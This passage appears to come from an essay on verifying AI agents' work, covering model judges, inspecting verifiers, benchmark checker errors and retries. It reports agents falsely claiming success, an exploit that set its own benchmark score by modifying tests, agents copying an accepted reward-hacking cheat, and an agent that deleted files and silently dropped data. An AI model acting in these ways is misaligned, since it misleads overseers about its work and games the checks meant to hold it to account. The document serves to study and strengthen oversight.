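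A reviewer can also help without new evidence if it is good enough to notice what the first agent missed in the same material. In tests reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a mid-range reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. The weakest reviewer changed none of 100 final answers but doubled token use.

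One query to the finance database shows whether the $100 expense has an approval on record, and a panel of reviewers can add little to that check. A reviewer could be more useful by comparing the receipt with the railway company's booking record, or by asking why an employee who works from home needed the ticket.

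## How accurate the verifiers are

A gate, result check or reviewer can give a wrong verdict because it misreads what happened or because it applies the wrong test of success. A result check that reads last night's copy of the ledger, for example, will miss the $100 that the company paid this morning. A check that correctly finds no PDF receipt for the payment, but fails it for that reason when the expense policy doesn't require one, is applying the wrong test. Better access to the system reduces misreading but doesn't correct a badly stated test.

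| Verifier | What it reads | How it can misread | How its test can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Records and fields that its author chose in advance | The field has moved, or the record is an old copy | It rejects a valid solution that its author did not foresee |
| Program written by a model | The places where the model expected to find evidence | It queries the wrong file or table | It adds a requirement, or omits one that company policy imposes |
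| Model judging a transcript | Messages, tool calls or screenshots | It takes "the refund is complete" as proof of a refund | It guesses what the user wanted |
| Agent that inspects the system | Files, databases and screens that it chooses to open | It stops before it finds the decisive record | It writes its own list of requirements, which may be wrong |

### Models that judge a transcript

An easy way to check an agent's report is to give another model the transcript and ask whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested this on about 200 customer-service runs, roughly half real successes and half false ones. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all now dated. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani turned into a score for how suspicious the run looked.

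The measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one:

AUROC = P(score of a false success > score of a real success)

Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1.

The highest score for any judge with any prompt was 0.64, which Sonnet 4.5 reached when it read the transcript without the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message. A checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn made little difference. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's description of the correct outcome, but Sonnet still reached only 0.63.

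Confident wording seems to be the main cause. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. When Advani compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which it admitted failure, the judges usually found the runs with the admission more suspicious.

In a second test, on AppWorld, the judges read only the sequence of calls that the agent had made to the apps, and the best AUROC was 0.54. They mistook long sequences for completed work, even if no call had changed anything. However, the low score is weaker evidence against the judges than it appears, because every run in this test had failed. The two groups differed only in whether the agent reported success or failure, so a judge that correctly marked every run as failed, with equal confidence, would have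 scored 0.5.

Advani also trained simple text classifiers to detect words and word pairs typical of false successes. They reached about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in their training data, and 0.95 on the AppWorld call sequences, where the same reservation applies. When a classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that nearly half the runs in its test were false successes, so even a perfect judge flagging 10% of the runs could have caught little more than a fifth of them.

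The classifiers don't read system state either. Half of the runs flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks, and AUROC was at most 0.70 when training on either domain and testing on the other. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in 20 to 25% of cases. These classifiers can help prioritize which payments to check against the ledger, but they can't show that a payment arrived.

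### An agent that inspects the system

Sun and colleagues compared three verifiers on the same finished runs from an Android phone, the desktop benchmark OSWorld, and ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. All three used the same small model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The generated program was a script the model wrote for each task and ran once on the machine. VeriCUA, the inspecting agent, first explored the machine, listed the requirements, and then chose which files, databases or screens to read.

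| Environment | False acceptance: model judge | False acceptance: generated program | False acceptance: VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% |

The generated programs had full access to the machine but did little better than a judge given one screenshot. On ScienceBoard, scripts written without inspecting the software sometimes queried the wrong place, so access to the state isn't enough unless the verifier queries the place where the answer is stored.

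VeriCUA uses an agent's completion message only to decide where to look, never as proof. Every finding must cite a check that the verifier ran, and the surrounding software, not the model, labels the result as an observation or as the agent's claim. On a live machine, a requirement counts as met only if stored data confirms it, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise, it remains unknown. In one Android run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Both other verifiers accepted the run, but the phone's media store showed all three clips.

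Sun and colleagues count VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections, which makes the verifier look stricter than it is. On OSWorld, VeriCUA failed to accept 28.7% of the real successes, compared with 25.0% for the model judge and 21.9% for the generated programs. VeriCUA's share is about 46 of 160 successes, calculated from the published rates. It left about 42 of these undecided and wrongly rejected about 4.

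About 79 of the 361 runs were undecided and still have to be resolved, and roughly half of those were failures. If the verdict on a payment is undecided, the next step should be to read the ledger again or refer the case to a person, not to retry the payment. Giving the verifier more access to stored data leaves fewer runs undecided. On the Android tasks, VeriCUA decided 45% of runs when it could only look at the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in both conditions.

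*AJ-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that, across 155 tasks, judges able to inspect the environment consistently beat judges that only read. The advantage depends partly on the model. On recorded runs, which leave less to inspect, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict in a single call 89.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% for VeriCUA on Gemini 3 Flash. On the hard cases, the two were almost level, at 69.7% and 70.4% respectively. Inspection also uses more tokens and time. On one set of Android tasks, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with about 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated program.

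### What an error rate means in use

A company that relies on a verifier wants to know how many of the accepted runs are real successes. This depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the verifier. Let π be the share of runs that truly succeed, r the share of real successes that the verifier accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then

P(real success | accepted) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

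Suppose that 20% of runs truly succeed, and that the verifiers perform as they did on OSWorld. Out of 1,000 runs, 200 are successes and 800 are failures:

| | Model judge | Generated program | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes accepted | 150 | 156 | 143 |
| Failures accepted | 223 | 207 | 111 |
| Real successes among accepted runs | 40% | 43% | 56% |

The model judge rejects 72% of failures, but most of the runs it accepts are still failures because there are four times as many failures as successes. If the agent succeeded in 90% of runs, 96% of the runs the model judge accepts would be successes, and 98% of those VeriCUA accepts. A verifier that is adequate for routine expenses can therefore be misleading for a task that the agent rarely completes.

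Retries make false acceptance more likely. Suppose an agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts its work, and makes ten wrong attempts. If each has an independent 13.9% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.139)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

The model judge accepts 27.9% of wrong attempts, so if its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong attempts is about 96%. To keep that chance below 5%, a verifier could accept only about 0.5% of wrong attempts.

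The chance that a mistake passes after repeated attempts also depends on whether the verifier's errors are independent. If the verifier always makes the same decision on the same kind of mistake, ten identical attempts are no more likely to pass than one. But an agent that varies its attempts is in effect searching for a mistake that the verifier misses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replaces the assumption of independence with a model of correlated errors, which is estimated from a pilot and also covers repeated calls to the same verifier.

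Retries also change which tasks the accepted results come from. In experiments on programming problems, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that agents solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder ones, where code that passed the tests was more often wrong. When wrong answers were penalized, further attempts soon brought little benefit and then did net harm. The formula above shows why. If only 2% of attempts at a task succeed, fewer than 10% of the attempts that VeriCUA accepts would be real successes. Limiting retries therefore protects the quality of the accepted work as well as saving computing costs.

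### Requirements that the verifier invents or misses

Even with all the evidence, a verifier can misjudge a run if its criteria are wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a checklist for each web task and then scores the run against it. Early checklists included criteria that the user had never asked for and the task did not need. They also penalised one early mistake several times, because later criteria depended on earlier ones. When a single call wrote the checklist and scored the run, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done, so the researchers separated the two steps. They informally estimate that better checklists produced about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels.

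They compared the finished system, the Universal Verifier, with two older judges on 106 runs that outside annotators had labelled.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, original model | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, original model | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

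On another 140 runs, the Universal Verifier wrongly accepted 1%, but the researchers had used those runs while developing it, so 8% is the safer estimate. It also rejected nearly a third of the real successes. Extra strictness doesn't explain the whole gain, because WebJudge with the same model rejected almost as many successes but accepted three times the share of failures.

Programs written by models have similar trouble with requirements. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, had one model, GLM-5.2, write verifiers under eight different set-ups. They measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

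κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On tau2-bench, κ ranged from 0.16 to 0.79 across set-ups that used the same model. The paper's own set-up scored highest, but it reached only 0.47 on the harder Terminal-Bench. The programs that ran made most of their mistakes by rejecting correct work.

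One difficulty is that the task text omits some requirements. A refund request may not mention that the agent must first get the customer's confirmation, because that rule is in company policy. Zhang and colleagues give the model a library of such rules and a list of the evidence the program will receive. If comparing the database before and after can settle a requirement, that comparison overrides the transcript. If no available evidence can show whether the agent met a requirement, the program must leave it unchecked rather than invent a substitute.

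They also run each new program on cases known to be wrong, such as the system before any work has been done. A program that accepts the untouched system gets one rewrite. The same test is easy to apply to the reimbursement. A result check for the $100 should fail when run on the ledger as it was before the payment.

People can miss a requirement too. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes an agent that moved bookmarks from a folder of notes into a single table and deleted 474 files. The owner counted the deletions, opened four files that the agent had kept, compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and found no discrepancies. A separately written program later found that 90 notes contained more than one web address and that the agent had copied only the first from each. The table had 723 rows and was missing another 196.

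The rows were accurate, so checking more of them would not have revealed the loss. A missing address has no row, and a sample drawn from the table can never include it. The check had to start from the notes, with the condition that every address in every note has a row:

{(n, u) : note n contains address u} ⊆ {(n, u) : the table has a row for u from n}

Comparing totals isn't enough either, because a table with one wrong address and one missing address can have the right number of rows. The owner recovered the missing addresses because the version history still contained the deleted files.

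That same night, eight agents each converted a different code repository and reported success. None updated the shared tracking document with all eight results, because each carefully left the others' work alone. A verifier that checked each assignment separately would have passed all eight and missed the unfinished update.

### Combining verifiers

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun et al., 2026) reports an unusually detailed audit of verifiers that work together. It is a benchmark of office and personal tasks across 35 simulated services. Fixed code checks the final records. Up to three model judges then compare the agent's changes with those of a reference solution, check the agent's final message, and check whether it followed instructions about how to work. A run must pass every applicable check.

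People reviewed the judges' verdicts on 200 runs:

| What the judge checks | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | 5 of 86 failures | 0 of 114 successes |
| The final message | 6 of 38 failures | 2 of 62 successes |
| Instructions about how to work | 0 of 47 failures | 0 of 53 successes |

The judge of the final message had the highest false acceptance rate, 16%. It had no access to the database or a record of the agent's actions, so it sometimes accepted claims it couldn't check. The judge of database changes did much better, but it compared them with a reference solution, which a company won't have for a new task.

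Taking the majority of three verdicts from each judge did not improve accuracy. Agreement with the human reviewers stayed at 97.5% for database changes and fell from 93% to 92% for final messages. The three verdicts rarely differed, because the same model read the same evidence each time. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, repeating VeriCUA's usual checks also brought only modest gains. Giving it new evidence, through a pass that looked at the screen, helped more. Its agreement with the official verdicts and the share of runs it decided both rose to 87%.

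Two verifiers that work differently can also expose each other's mistakes. Yang and colleagues looked for runs on which the fixed code and the database judge disagreed. A model reviewed a sample of these and estimated that the code had wrongly rejected about 2.1% of all runs and the judge about 2.6%. Another of the code's rules rejected a message that postponed a software release, because the message contained the words "deploy tonight". The researchers then corrected the overly strict rules. A company can use such disagreements to decide which runs its reviewers should check, although this won't reveal errors that both verifiers make.

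### When the official answer is wrong

Researchers usually measure a verifier's error rate against a benchmark's official checker, which may itself be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

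The share of correct work rejected varied with the kind of check. OSWorld's checkers rejected valid solutions in 14% of the sampled failures, often because the agent had taken a route that the author had not expected. WorkArena, which checks particular records and fields in business software, had no detected errors in 24. That is encouraging for checks like the ledger comparison, but 24 cases are few. If n tests reveal no errors, the true error rate p could still plausibly be as high as the value that solves

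(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 12% for n = 24 and about 1% for n = 300. The audit also covered only recorded failures, so it says nothing about false acceptances.

These errors also affect the VeriCUA figures. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were correct verdicts on runs that the official checker had failed by mistake. Counting those 18 runs as successes would lower VeriCUA's false acceptance rate from 13.9% to about 5.5%, and the chance that at least one of ten independent wrong attempts passes from 78% to about 43%. The other two verifiers' rates may be too high for the same reason, so correcting only VeriCUA's could bias a comparison.

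Official checkers also accept wrong work. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks chosen from the rest still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. An exploit scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and the checker relied on their output, so the agent could in effect set its own score.

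Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found a simpler case in a clinical benchmark. Its tool returns a message that each change to a record has been executed, although by design it changes nothing. The grader accepts that message as evidence, so the score shows only whether the agent sent the expected request. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) classifies faulty reference solutions separately from faulty grading scripts. Correcting the script does not help if the reference solution it compares runs with is wrong.

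### When other agents see an accepted cheat

In a multi-agent system, a false acceptance can affect later work as well as the run that passed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which required a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code to produce that answer, but an honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed. Teams shared a record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

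When the record showed only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after a teammate's cheat appeared there as accepted. Changing only the label on the cheat changed the result, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. Telling agents in one line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. The effect also carried over to new problems within a conversation. Even with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

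An accurate verifier did not stop agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was almost always marked as rejected. Other agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might help. Vaid did not test this directly, but in large teams with an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but after a warning, 82% still cheated if the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label.

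Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work. For the reimbursement, a gate that checks only whether the approval field contains text would create a similar risk. If one agent gets a payment through by filling in the field itself, other agents that can see it worked may do the same.

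### Whether verifiers only push the problem back

If an agent's claims need a verifier because the agent may be wrong, then the verifier, which may also be wrong, seems to need one too, and so does every verifier after it. A sceptic can therefore argue that checking never produces a verdict anyone has reason to trust.

Many checks are easier to get right than the actions they verify, contrary to the argument's assumption that every level is about as hard as the one below it. An agent has to read emails, find the right expense and interpret the policy to propose the $100 payment, but a program can check the amount by comparing two numbers. A programmer can read the program's few lines of code, test them on expenses with known errors and then use them for every payment. The program may still contain a mistake, but people can find it and correct it once, whereas a model that checks transcripts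 may make a new mistake on each one.

Many tasks contain some parts of this kind and some that are harder. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) separates the two. If an agent claims that a user's savings goal is $20,000, software looks up the stored goal and compares the numbers. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the cited source, without the first agent's reasoning. The regress of models checking models therefore continues only for claims that need interpretation, because those depend on the second model's judgement.

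An exact comparison stops the regress only if it compares the right things. The owner of the 474 files could check each row against its note with near certainty, but the error was in something the check didn't cover. Code can't show that a list of requirements is complete, so somebody who understands the task has to review it.

Reading more of the system can't settle whether an agent succeeded when success is a matter of judgement. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent has answered "where is NeurIPS 2025 being hosted?" if it omits the conference's second venue in Mexico City, and whether a restaurant booking counts if the agent used a different website from the one the user named. Their human annotators agreed only moderately on whether runs had succeeded (κ of 0.53 to 0.57), and the Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well (0.58). After seeing the verifier's reasoning,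 the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real errors or deferred to a persuasive explanation.

Experts who write careful guidelines can also disagree about what counts as success. When Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that another project's annotators had called successful, they rejected 8 under their own definition. A third group might use yet another definition, and no database records which one is correct.

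A company can still decide whose judgement counts. The finance database shows whether the manager approved the train ticket, but she decides whether the journey was necessary. If a reviewing model thinks it was unnecessary, that is a reason to ask her before the payment goes out.
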